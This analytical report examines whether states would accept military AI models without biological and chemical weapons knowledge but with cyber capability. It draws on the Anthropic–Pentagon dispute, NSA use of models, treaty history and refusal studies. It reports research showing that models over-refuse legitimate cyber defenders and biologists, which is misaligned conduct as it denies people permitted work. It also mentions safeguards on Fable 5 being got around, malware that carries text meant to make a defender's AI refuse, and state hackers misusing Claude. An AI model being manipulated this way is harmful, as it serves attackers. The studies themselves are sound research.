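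The department had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation. The judge found that the department had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and noted that the government was still discussing how to work with the company on its Mythos model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude's continued use. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Unless the court does, the department may keep excluding Claude from its systems.

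The dispute partly confirms the third premise, because when a developer insisted on restrictions, the state turned to that developer's competitors. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. However, a Pentagon official admitted to Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because the other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government work. A developer with the best model therefore has some bargaining power, at least until the others catch up.

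However, the disputed restrictions covered mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that operate without human involvement, not hacking, which Anthropic had already allowed. The department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said during the dispute that it had no interest in either use, and he called such surveillance illegal. The department had worked under both restrictions for more than a year, and Amodei knew of no case in which they had hindered the armed forces' use of Claude.

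The proposal assumes that a state will accept a limit that takes away nothing it wants. The dispute with Anthropic casts doubt on that assumption, because the department objected mainly to who had set the limit. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Trump wrote that the decision belonged to the commander-in-chief. A developer that removed biological and chemical weapons knowledge from a military model on its own initiative could expect the same reaction, even from officials who would never want to use that knowledge.

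Removing the knowledge might still provoke less resentment than a rule against using it. Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator, complained that Anthropic expected officials to call in the middle of an operation to ask for an exception. If the model lacked the knowledge, the developer couldn't grant exceptions by phone and so would have no such continuing role. The department would know what the model couldn't do before signing the contract, and could treat the gap like any other product limitation. The objection would largely disappear if the government itself ordered a model without the knowledge.

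### What "lawful" would mean for biological and chemical safeguards

A clause allowing all lawful uses would replace the developer's own ban on biological and chemical weapons, but developing them would still be illegal because American criminal law forbids it to soldiers and civilians alike. Anthropic's general policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, forbids customers to develop these weapons or to modify them to evade detection or medical treatment. After the break with the department, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* said that the company supported all lawful national security uses apart from its two exceptions. Taken literally, that position leaves biological and chemical weapons to the law alone, which would change little on paper because the contract and the law forbid the same thing.

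Refusals and classifiers are more vulnerable, because they respond to the subject of a request and much military work on these subjects is lawful. If a classifier stopped an army doctor from learning how to treat a soldier who had breathed in a nerve agent, the department could cite the clause, since the doctor's purpose is lawful, and ask the developer to loosen the classifier. It could make the same argument for vaccine researchers and for engineers who test gas masks. Once the developer had loosened the classifier for all of them, it might block few of a weapons designer's questions.

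The clause's effect on missing knowledge is less clear. Permission to use a model for any lawful purpose doesn't guarantee that the model will be good at every lawful task, so a developer could sign the clause and still deliver a model without any knowledge of virology. But the department could require a certain standard of performance in medicine or chemical defence, which would give it a good reason to reject the model.

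There is no public sign that the department asked Anthropic either to lift its biological and chemical safeguards or to keep them. The judge's account of the negotiations, Amodei's statement and Axios' report don't mention the subject. This omission is only weak evidence that the department doesn't care either way, because Anthropic's policy allows it to agree special terms with governments, and ConductAtlas points out that the public can't find out which exceptions it has granted.

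The closest thing to a request came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's prompts. According to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with the government and other companies so that the CDC could use the model in a way that suited its "mission and expertise". The order doesn't give the subject of the prompts, but biology is a reasonable guess because the CDC works on disease. If that is right, a government did need a biological restriction relaxed, but to protect public health.

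Meanwhile, developers are tightening restrictions for ordinary customers. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. According to a news report carried by WDBO, an American radio station, the company had added stronger safeguards to its latest models to restrict biological research that could also help someone make a weapon. A government agency that relies on the commercial version may therefore be refused more often than the CDC was.

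### What the NSA wanted, and what it wanted stopped

Evidence of government demand for cyber capability is much easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials beforehand and later extended access to government partners. Also in April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, was starting to use the model. In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations.

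If the Financial Times is right, one part of the Defense Department was calling Anthropic a supply chain risk while another was using the company's strongest hacking model to break into foreign networks. That would be the best single piece of evidence for the third premise. The claim needs some caution because intelligence agencies rarely confirm how they carry out operations, and the court record shows only that the press had reported the NSA's use of Mythos. Even if the NSA did use the model, we don't know how much it contributed or how much the agency would have lost without it.

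The government also wanted limits on what others could do with these models. In June 2026 its intervention took both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Axios' *"They screwed us"* (2026) described this as a blunt instrument that officials used in haste. AI Catalog, a website that summarises other outlets' reporting, gives an account of the cause. The White House adviser David Sacks said that someone had got around Fable 5's safeguards, a Chinese group had gained access to the model, and Amodei had refused to fix the flaw. Anthropic replied that the flaw wasn't serious. Here the government was asking a developer to strengthen a safeguard on a model that the public could use.

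In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The remark concerned a voluntary programme in which the government tests developers' models, and the official did not say which companies were taking part. Testing a model is different from using it to attack someone, but the agency would learn early what each new model could do, which would be useful to its hackers as well as its testers.

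The clearest request for restraint became public in December 2026, when The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and state secrets private. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

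VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traced the request to private conversations that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models before release, and that the NSA did more of the scrutiny than the public knew.

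OpenAI and Anthropic responded in a joint statement on 5 December, saying that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and didn't affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

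The third premise still holds after the NSA's request, but it needs to be stated more exactly. States want cyber capability for their own use and would like others to have less of it. The agency asked developers to hold back a cyber capability, but it did not ask them to destroy what they had found or to make their models forget it. It wanted the work to continue, if at all, in a small group that it could monitor. A state whose own banks, hospitals and armed forces depend on encryption has good reason to keep such knowledge from spreading, and an intelligence agency has an equally good reason to keep it for itself.

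That fits the half of the proposal that lifts cyber limits on a military version and keeps them on a public version. It also means the military version would be unusually valuable to steal.

### Different limits for different users

OpenAI and Anthropic already lift restrictions for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. WWT's *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post by a technology services company, recommends that security teams apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Both programmes reduce refusals when approved users do defensive work, such as analysing malicious software or checking whether a repair has fixed a flaw. Anthropic's general policy already allows users to do this work on their own systems or with the owner's permission, and its programme is for users whose permitted work triggers the automatic safeguards.

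The companies have made similar arrangements for biology. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, which covers the model's risks and safeguards, describes special access for life science researchers, including some who work on biodefence. Approved customers get detailed answers to dual-use questions but still can't get help turning an organism into a weapon. Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and its separate programme for biologists also open particular domains to the people who need them.

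These arrangements show that a developer can sell different capability profiles and that customers will accept them. They also allow a model to give a vetted vaccine researcher an answer that it withholds from a stranger, whereas removal would deny the answer to both. But vetting works only as long as the developer decides who gets which version and controls the safeguards, and the developer does neither in a classified military network.

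### What cyber refusals cost defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured part of what a state would lose without cyber capability by studying models' refusals to help people protect a network. The experiment used 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. Because all the requests came from defenders, any refusal was a mistake.

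The researchers put the requests to three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined outright, deflected the request or offered only vague advice. Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. Refusals were also concentrated in urgent work. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to break into and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. They refused no requests about reading system logs, a task that shares little vocabulary with hacking.

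Models refused 21.8% of requests in which defenders said they were authorised or taking part in the competition, and 11.6% of requests without such an explanation. When Campbell and colleagues removed the explanation from the refused requests, the refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. They suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers often make them. Models refused 50% of requests that combined a suspicious word with a claim of authority.

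The 2.72 figure does not isolate the effect of the words themselves. The models apparently reacted to how closely a request resembled a harmful one, and a defender's questions often resemble an attacker's. Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse, scoring the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on suspicious words and claims of authority scored 0.572, while those based on a numerical summary of each request's whole meaning scored 0.827.

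*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Fichman, Bodenheimer and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing refusal policies on similar grounds. Many ban broad topics, which obstructs legitimate defenders and can still fail to stop an attacker who disguises a request or splits it into harmless-looking parts. The paper proposes that developers compare how much an answer would help an attacker with how much it would help a defender. WWT adds that some attackers now put text into malicious software to make a defender's AI model refuse to examine it.

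This is good evidence for lifting cyber refusals for a military's defenders, but weaker evidence about what the military would lose if the model lacked the knowledge itself. The models are two years old, the defenders were students, and a person who meets a refusal can rephrase the question or do the work by hand. An AI agent working alone may not be able to do either, so refusals could do more harm to the automated defences that armed forces are likely to want. Removing cyber knowledge would do even more harm, since rephrasing would not help. It would also make the model worse at programming, because finding flaws in programs takes much the same skill as writing good programs.

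### Evidence from other governments

The British government is open about wanting offensive cyber capability. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for a new Cyber and Electromagnetic Command, which would coordinate offensive operations with the National Cyber Force. This recommendation isn't a request to an AI developer to lift a restriction.

Britain has helped strengthen safeguards against biological misuse. In September 2025, OpenAI described how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had looked for weaknesses in the safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 so that the company could fix them. This work concerned products for the general public, and a government can want strong biological safeguards in public products while still wanting its own scientists to have a model without those safeguards.

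Chinese state hackers have apparently obtained an American model's help without asking the developer to change anything. Amodei's statement says that Anthropic shut down attempts to misuse Claude in cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party. The company had disclosed one such campaign, against about thirty organisations, in November 2025. Attackers who go to this trouble presumably find the model's offensive cyber capability useful, and a state that can get that capability this way has little reason to accept a domestic model without it.

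China has also published the official document that comes closest to proposing the removal of biological and chemical weapons knowledge from military AI. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, recommends that developers select training data strictly to exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. China is competing with the United States in military AI, but the framework is voluntary and doesn't bind the Chinese armed forces.

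In the American cases, the Defense Department argued with Anthropic over a contract, the CDC needed fewer refusals, and the vetting programmes adjust refusals and classifiers. None of these required a developer to remove knowledge from a model. They therefore show a good deal about which safeguards a government will tolerate on a model that still has the knowledge, but almost nothing about whether it would buy a model without that knowledge.

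## What a state would lose: defence against banned weapons

A state that complies with both treaties has no use for biological or chemical weapons, but it may have to protect its people from someone else's. The treaties permit this defensive work, which requires much of the knowledge a weapons designer would need. Enemark points out in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that scientists who defend people against a germ have to understand how it causes disease, how it escapes the immune system and why some drugs fail against it. Anyone developing a new biological weapon would have to understand the same things.

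The second premise is that a state loses little it wants by lacking this knowledge. Whether that is true depends on which of its employees would go without it.

### Lawful tasks that draw on the knowledge

A health office can detect an outbreak without knowing its cause by watching for sudden clusters of patients with the same symptoms. But scientists need knowledge of specific agents to tell an attack from a natural outbreak, or to build a sensor that reacts to one substance and ignores many harmless ones.

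Doctors, vaccine developers and the engineers who design masks and suits also depend on knowledge that an attacker could use. The engineers, for example, need to know how an agent gets through filters and fabrics, and how long it stays dangerous on a surface. Few of these people need to know how to make an agent in quantity, although they may need a colleague who can make a little for tests.

Attribution means working out who carried out an attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biosecurity, treats it as a form of deterrence, since an attacker who expects to be identified has more to lose. In 2001 someone posted anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. The FBI compared the bacteria in the letters with laboratory samples, traced them to a flask at the US Army's biodefence institute in Maryland,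 and concluded that a scientist there had sent the letters. The scientist died before he could stand trial. In 2011 the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

Intelligence analysts have to recognise a foreign weapons programme from fragments of evidence. According to Enemark, American forces found before the 1991 Gulf War that captured Iraqi soldiers had antibodies against anthrax, which was one reason the Americans began to worry that Iraq would use anthrax. An analyst would have needed some knowledge of anthrax to notice this clue, and might have needed more to see the innocent explanation, that Iraq was protecting its troops against somebody else's anthrax.

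OPCW inspectors do similar work at chemical plants, judging whether the equipment and records match the owner's declaration. (The BWC has no inspectors.) The people who destroy old weapons need to know how the makers built them and how the contents have aged. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical stockpile in 2023, but Belgian bomb disposal teams still collect gas shells from the First World War, and Japan is still destroying munitions that its army abandoned in China. Among these defenders, analysts, inspectors and disposal teams come closest to needing a weapons designer's knowledge.

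### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

On 4 September 2001 The New York Times disclosed three secret American projects that pushed the limits of what a state may do in the name of defence. All three were threat assessments, in which defenders find out what an enemy could do by trying parts of it themselves. Most of what the public knows about them comes from the three reporters who wrote the story.

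In Project Clear Vision (1997–2000), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) commissioned copies of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for spreading bacteria, and had them tested with a harmless filling to learn how well the weapon would work. Enemark considers this the most likely of the three to have broken the BWC. The treaty's exception for protective purposes covers biological agents, but not weapons and delivery equipment "designed" for hostile use. Enemark writes that a rifle is still designed to fire bullets, even if someone intends to stir paint with it. James Leonard, who led the original American negotiations on the treaty, explained that the negotiators never meant to allow delivery devices for defence. Otherwise, states could have built every component of a weapon and called it protective.

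Officials had disagreed about this before the tests. Some of the government's lawyers argued that the experiments were legal as long as nobody intended an attack, while others replied that "a bomb was a bomb was a bomb". Rosenberg (2003), in *Defending Against Biodefence*, reports that the CIA's lawyers approved the project and that CIA officials said the bomblets were not working weapons because they had no fuses. American criminal law may have encouraged them, because its exemption for protective purposes, unlike the treaty's, covers delivery systems. The critics have the better argument about the treaty, since its drafters put the exemption in one paragraph and left it out of the next.

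Project Bacchus tested in 1999 and 2000 whether a terrorist could build an anthrax plant from openly sold equipment without any government noticing. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the U.S. Department of Defense, built a small plant in Nevada for the test. According to the department's *News Briefing* (2001), the researchers used only harmless simulants and studied signs that could reveal such a plant. Enemark accepts that a small amount of a harmless product could have a peaceful purpose, but he calls the project's legality questionable at best because the plant itself might count as equipment designed for hostile use.

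Project Jefferson was a Defense Intelligence Agency programme that began in 1997. The controversy concerned one part of it, a plan to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in a journal, to check whether the American vaccine still protected against it. The United States had asked Russia for a sample but not received one. Enemark writes as if the project had made the strain, but the Defense Department's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, said at the briefing that nobody in the government had yet done so. She said the government planned to proceed once the legal reviews and briefings to Congress were complete, and that the BWC allows limited quantities of an agent for protective study.

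A senior official in Russia's Munitions Agency disagreed. He said that states may develop vaccines, but that "developing a new strain of anthrax would be a violation of the ban" (*Controversial US Biological Warfare Research*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 2001). Enemark leans towards the American view in this case because the strain was a known threat, but objects to creating agents that no enemy is known to have.

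Rosenberg, who chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, doubts that such work helps defenders. An enemy could modify a germ in so many ways that nobody can guess which modification to prepare for, so she thinks general measures and worst-case assumptions would serve just as well. US Army experts once held a similar view. In 1989 the commander of the Army's infectious disease institute said it would be "absurd" to create disease-causing organisms just to test therapies.

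If Rosenberg is right, a state could give up its knowledge of how to make germs more dangerous and lose little of its defence. Her argument is convincing for hypothetical agents, but less so for the Russian strain. An army that relies on one vaccine would want to know whether it fails against that strain before its soldiers are exposed. In any case, the American government wanted the knowledge enough to seek repeated legal reviews for it, so the second premise is false for at least some parts of a state that says it is obeying the treaty.

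### What agencies want from AI

The US Army's 2026 biodefence strategy aims to prepare the Army to "deploy, fight, and win decisively in a bio-contested environment" by 2035 (Tucker, 2026, *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to ‘fight through’ it*). In the strategy's foreword, former Army secretary Dan Driscoll warned that AI and biotechnology were making biological weapons much easier to engineer, and that adversaries saw them as a way to disrupt American logistics and mobilisation.

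The Army also wants to use AI for its own defence. *Army turning to AI in its fight against biological threats* (Vincent, 2026) describes a strategy to combine environmental, clinical, logistics, chemical, biological and intelligence data and have AI look for outbreaks before they spread. Lieutenant Colonel David Kingery, the strategy's lead author, said that AI would speed up the early analysis and that a human would always be involved. Alison Tamasi, a division chief at the Army agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, said the strategy has no offensive angle.

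Officials at the Department of Homeland Security say that new technologies are forcing them to rethink how they detect biological agents (Graham 2026, *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*). The Pentagon and the National Institutes of Health have agreed to work together on treatments, diagnostics and protective equipment (Mauroni 2026, *USANCA's Fever Dream to Manage Biodefense*). Mauroni also complains that many officials and think tanks exaggerate biological threats, sometimes to establish their own importance or find new funding, so an agency's claim to need AI for biodefence is not proof that it does.

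Outside government, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) made AI its sixteenth technology priority. The commission wants the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnostics, new vaccines and drugs, and microbial forensics (the laboratory side of attribution).

These plans require different amounts of weapons knowledge. Surveillance mainly involves sorting data, and a model with clinical knowledge of diseases can do much of it. Forensics and drug development require more detailed knowledge of the properties of particular agents. Officials have said much less about AI for chemical defence. The Army's planned system would include chemical data among its inputs, but the officials in Vincent's report describe no use specific to nerve agents or other chemical weapons.

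### Whether safeguards have hindered researchers

Safeguards have already interfered with public health work. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Claude's restrictions blocked CDC researchers working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* includes a remark by Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who described using leading AI models for bioengineering in May 2026 as a daily frustration.

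Wintermute and 15 co-authors (2026) measured the problem with a test, BioSecBench-Refusal. They gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published biology and 46 fictional tasks that looked like real research but concealed a hazard. A good safeguard would allow the routine tasks and block the hazardous ones. Across 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused the routine tasks about as often as the hazardous ones, or more often.

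Most of the refusals came from filters that providers apply before the model starts to reason about the task, but nearly all of the refusals by xAI's Grok 4.6 came from the model itself. LatchBio found that Grok's safeguards did not reduce its performance on LatchBio's other biology tests, so a safeguard against biological misuse need not obstruct ordinary research.

Some requests are hard even for an expert to classify. In September 2026 Anthropic described a researcher who asked Claude to help draft a grant proposal for making the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and more dangerous. According to Fox Business's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the company blocked the request but acknowledged that such research can help scientists develop vaccines and treatments.

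All this evidence concerns refusals and filters, but removing knowledge would fail in a different way. A model without the dangerous knowledge would have less need of a filter, so it could try to answer every question. Vaccine researchers might get more help from it than from a filtered model if engineers could remove only what is useful for a weapon. But if engineers removed too much, the CDC could not fix the problem by asking the developer to relax a setting.

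### Who needs a model that knows

The defenders described so far mostly work in laboratories, hospitals and specialist units, but most military users of a general model do other jobs. Suppose a staff officer asks such a model how to move a brigade through a port that the enemy may attack with a nerve agent. The plan depends on how long dockers can work in protective suits, how many casualties the hospitals could treat, where to put the decontamination teams and which other port could take the ships. A useful answer requires knowledge of what the agent does and how people protect themselves from it, but not of how to make the agent or load it into a weapon.

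The same holds for a supply clerk who orders antidotes and for a medic who has to recognise poisoning. The U.S. Army's wish to involve everyone in biodefence does little to change this. The 2021 version of its strategy, *The Army Biological Defense Strategy*, concluded from COVID-19 that specialist units are critical but success takes a unified effort across the whole force. Tamasi calls the new plan a "whole-of-Army" priority. But an infantry company contributes by reporting illness early, wearing its equipment correctly and getting vaccinated, which takes no knowledge of weapon design.

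Cyber work needs even less weapons knowledge, with one exception. A model can protect a hospital's network without knowing any virology. But if a spy agency used a model without weapons knowledge to break into a foreign laboratory's network and search its files, the model could miss the one document that revealed a weapons programme. The agency could reduce this risk by having the model collect everything about biology or chemistry for specialists to review, but they would have more to read, and the model would still need enough science to recognise the subject.

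For a general military model, the first half of the second premise is plausible if the developer leaves in knowledge of symptoms, treatment, protection and the effects of an attack. It is much less plausible if the developer removes all of virology, as Roger's list does, because medics and planners would lose knowledge they use. It is false for government laboratories, because some of them need much of what an attacker would need. A state would not accept a rule that kept every model from helping those laboratories.

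### A separate model for specialists

The state could give those laboratories a model of their own. A few hundred vetted specialists would use a version with weapons knowledge, perhaps on an isolated network that recorded every question, and the rest of the armed forces would use a version without it. Commercial developers' trusted-access programmes already treat biologists differently from the public. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* applies the same idea in a test of AI models. Under its standard, models should refuse some questions from everyone, answer questions about harmless biology for everyone, and answer dual-use research questions only for verified researchers.

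Under the CWC, a state normally makes its Schedule 1 chemicals in a single small facility. A specialist model would follow this precedent by confining the knowledge to a few people, although no inspector would visit it unless the state agreed.

One disadvantage is delay. A field hospital facing an unfamiliar poison would have to contact the specialists, who might be asleep on another continent or unreachable because an enemy had cut communications. Armies already accept some delay when they send samples to a reference laboratory, and a general model that kept its medical knowledge could advise on treatment in the meantime. The state would also have to pay for a second model and keep it up to date. If it spent too little, its biodefence scientists could end up with an older and weaker model than the general one.

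Restricting access also keeps out people who could contribute. A user on OpenAI's forum complains in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* that ordinary academics get blanket refusals while selected institutions get access, and mentions scientists in Brazil. Okutani argues in *Structuring Biodefense* that the US Army's open medical research produced better vaccines and treatments without a secret offensive programme beside it, and that the secrecy imposed after 2001 would leave the country with fewer ways to defend itself. The same objection would apply to a secret model, because outside scientists could not use it or correct its mistakes.

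A closely held model might also alarm other governments. Enemark notes that states tend to judge one another by capabilities because they can't observe intentions. The United States had mentioned none of its three projects in the annual declarations that BWC members exchange to build trust. A rival that learned of a secret model full of weapons knowledge could draw the same conclusions as from a secret bomblet. In 2002 a group of non-governmental organisations recommended that states disclose the type and location of their biodefence work even when they keep the results confidential. A state could follow this advice by declaring that the model exists, which laboratory runs it and what it is for, without giving anyone access.

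Vetting doesn't remove the danger from insiders. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the attacker was someone the government trusted to defend against anthrax. Recording every question might deter such a person or help to catch them. A general model with the knowledge left in would give far more people the same opportunity.

Keeping the number of users small is the harder problem. According to Enemark, annual US spending on biodefence rose from $414 million to $7.6 billion between fiscal years 2001 and 2005, and work that had once belonged to the military spread to various agencies. Each could have given a sensible reason for joining in, and the Army, the CIA, Homeland Security, the CDC and the National Institutes of Health could all give one today for using the specialist model, as could their contractors and allies. If enough exceptions were granted, the restricted model would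 be in general use.

Agencies may also pass work to whichever of them has the loosest rules. Rosenberg cites the report of a 2000 meeting of American and British defence officials on non-lethal weapons. The report stated that the relevant treaties, including the BWC, did not apply to the US Departments of Justice and Energy, and suggested that the Defense Department make arrangements with them for technologies it was not allowed to pursue. The claim about the BWC is legally wrong, since the treaty binds the whole state, but it shows how officials may try to get around a limit on their own department.

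A government could cap the number of users, make each permission expire and require a single office's approval for every new one. That office would need the authority to refuse powerful agencies even when they have good reasons for asking. The United States has no obvious candidate for this role. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that no single federal agency has ever been responsible for biosecurity.

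## Cheating, mistrust and the wish to keep an option open

A government with no plans for biological or chemical weapons may still hesitate to give up knowledge of them if it thinks a rival is secretly building some, and states have good historical grounds for such suspicion. The second premise therefore has to hold for a suspicious state as well as a trusting one.

### The Soviet and Syrian programmes

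The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and soon expanded its biological weapons work into the largest programme of its kind in history. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe it in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes presented as makers of vaccines and medicines. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

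In 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States concluded that the anthrax came from a biological weapons facility, as New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* recounts, but could not prove this from outside. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the American government, at first found the meat story plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military site. Other governments did not learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until 1989, when one of its senior scientists defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

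Mistrust helped to keep the Soviet programme going. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but Ken Alibek, once the second most senior official at Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed this was a lie. He changed his mind in 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found no sign of an active weapons programme. American intelligence may have encouraged the Soviet belief, since it used double agents to pass Moscow false reports about American weapons research. Nobody has shown how much those reports influenced Soviet decisions.

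Syria broke the CWC, which it joined in 2013 after a nerve agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. By the following year, the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile. But President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons until late in the civil war, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026). International investigators blamed his government for several attacks, including one with the nerve agent sarin in 2017. Syria and its ally Russia denied the charges. In April 2021, the CWC's members suspended Syria's voting rights.

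Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government has been helping inspectors find what he left behind. The inspections have gone on for years, and the OPCW (2026) report for the month to 23 February 2026 was the 149th in the series. The inspectors could confirm that Syria had destroyed what it declared, but they had no reliable way to confirm that it had declared everything.

### Current accusations and denials

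In its annual compliance report, the U.S. State Department (2025) raised concerns about four members of the Biological Weapons Convention. Each has either given the other members a different account or told them nothing.

| State | American finding | What the state has declared |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive biological weapons programme | "Nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research |
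| North Korea | Has an offensive programme | Nothing to report in 1990, and no declaration since |
| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | Only "some defensive studies" |
| China | Has done research with possible weapons uses, and may not have eliminated an old programme | No offensive programme, past or present |

The department believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and is now modernising some of the old sites. Its finding on Iran is closest to the worry in the second premise. The department believes that Iran could turn legitimate research on health and biodefence into a capability to make lethal agents if its leaders ordered this, but doesn't know whether they have chosen to keep that option. It also believes that China can probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work with possible weapons uses. An American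 official who shares this belief would not be much reassured to learn that the Chinese army's own model lacked virology knowledge.

The accusations about chemical weapons are more recent. In July 2025 the United States told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was using chemical munitions in Ukraine, including the choking agent chloropicrin (United States, 2025). The OPCW has found chemical agents in munitions from the front lines but has not said who used them. Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of making chemical weapons. In February 2026 five European countries accused Russia of murdering the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a chemical weapon, according to *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a US think tank. Stricker (2026) reports that the United States accepted the finding as credible.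 Russian authorities had attributed the death to natural causes.

China admits it had a small offensive chemical weapons programme, which it declared in 1997 and has since dismantled. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* cites more than 500 OPCW inspections that support this. No comparable body can confirm or refute China's declarations about biological weapons.

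Russia also makes accusations, claiming that military-biological work took place at US-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the head of Russia's radiation, chemical and biological defence troops said newly declassified American documents supported this claim. RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine* says the release concerned funding for more than 120 laboratories, some of which study dangerous pathogens. Public health services also study pathogens such as plague, so funding a laboratory that does so is not evidence of a weapons programme. An article in Lawfare calls the Russian claim disinformation and says the funding helps countries track outbreaks. Russia took its complaint to the UN Security Council in 2022,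 but only China voted with it for an investigation.

Such claims can still persuade people. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* repeats a Russian ambassador's accusation that Germany ran a military biological programme in Ukraine, and treats it as more credible because Germany missed its annual declaration in 2026 for the first time in 40 years. This lapse is poor evidence of a weapons programme, but officials in Moscow may disagree.

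American findings deserve some scepticism as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* says the report's 2020 edition offered little evidence for its charges. An earlier edition showed that American policymakers and intelligence analysts disagreed about whether Cuba was pursuing biological weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Names Alleged Treaty Violators*. The worst mistake concerned Iraq, which the United States invaded in 2003 partly because of chemical and biological weapons programmes that American investigators later found no longer existed. A government can therefore keep an option open in response to a threat that doesn't exist, as the Soviet Union may have done.

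### Inspectors for chemicals, none for germs

The two treaties differ greatly in how they help a government that suspects another of cheating. Under the CWC, a member that suspects another of hiding something can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in that country at short notice, in addition to the OPCW's routine visits. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years, partly because an accuser that finds nothing is embarrassed and reveals what its spies know. Stricker wants inspections at suspect Russian sites, and wants members to suspend Russia's voting rights if it refuses them. The inspectorate also needs money, and Koblentz reports that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

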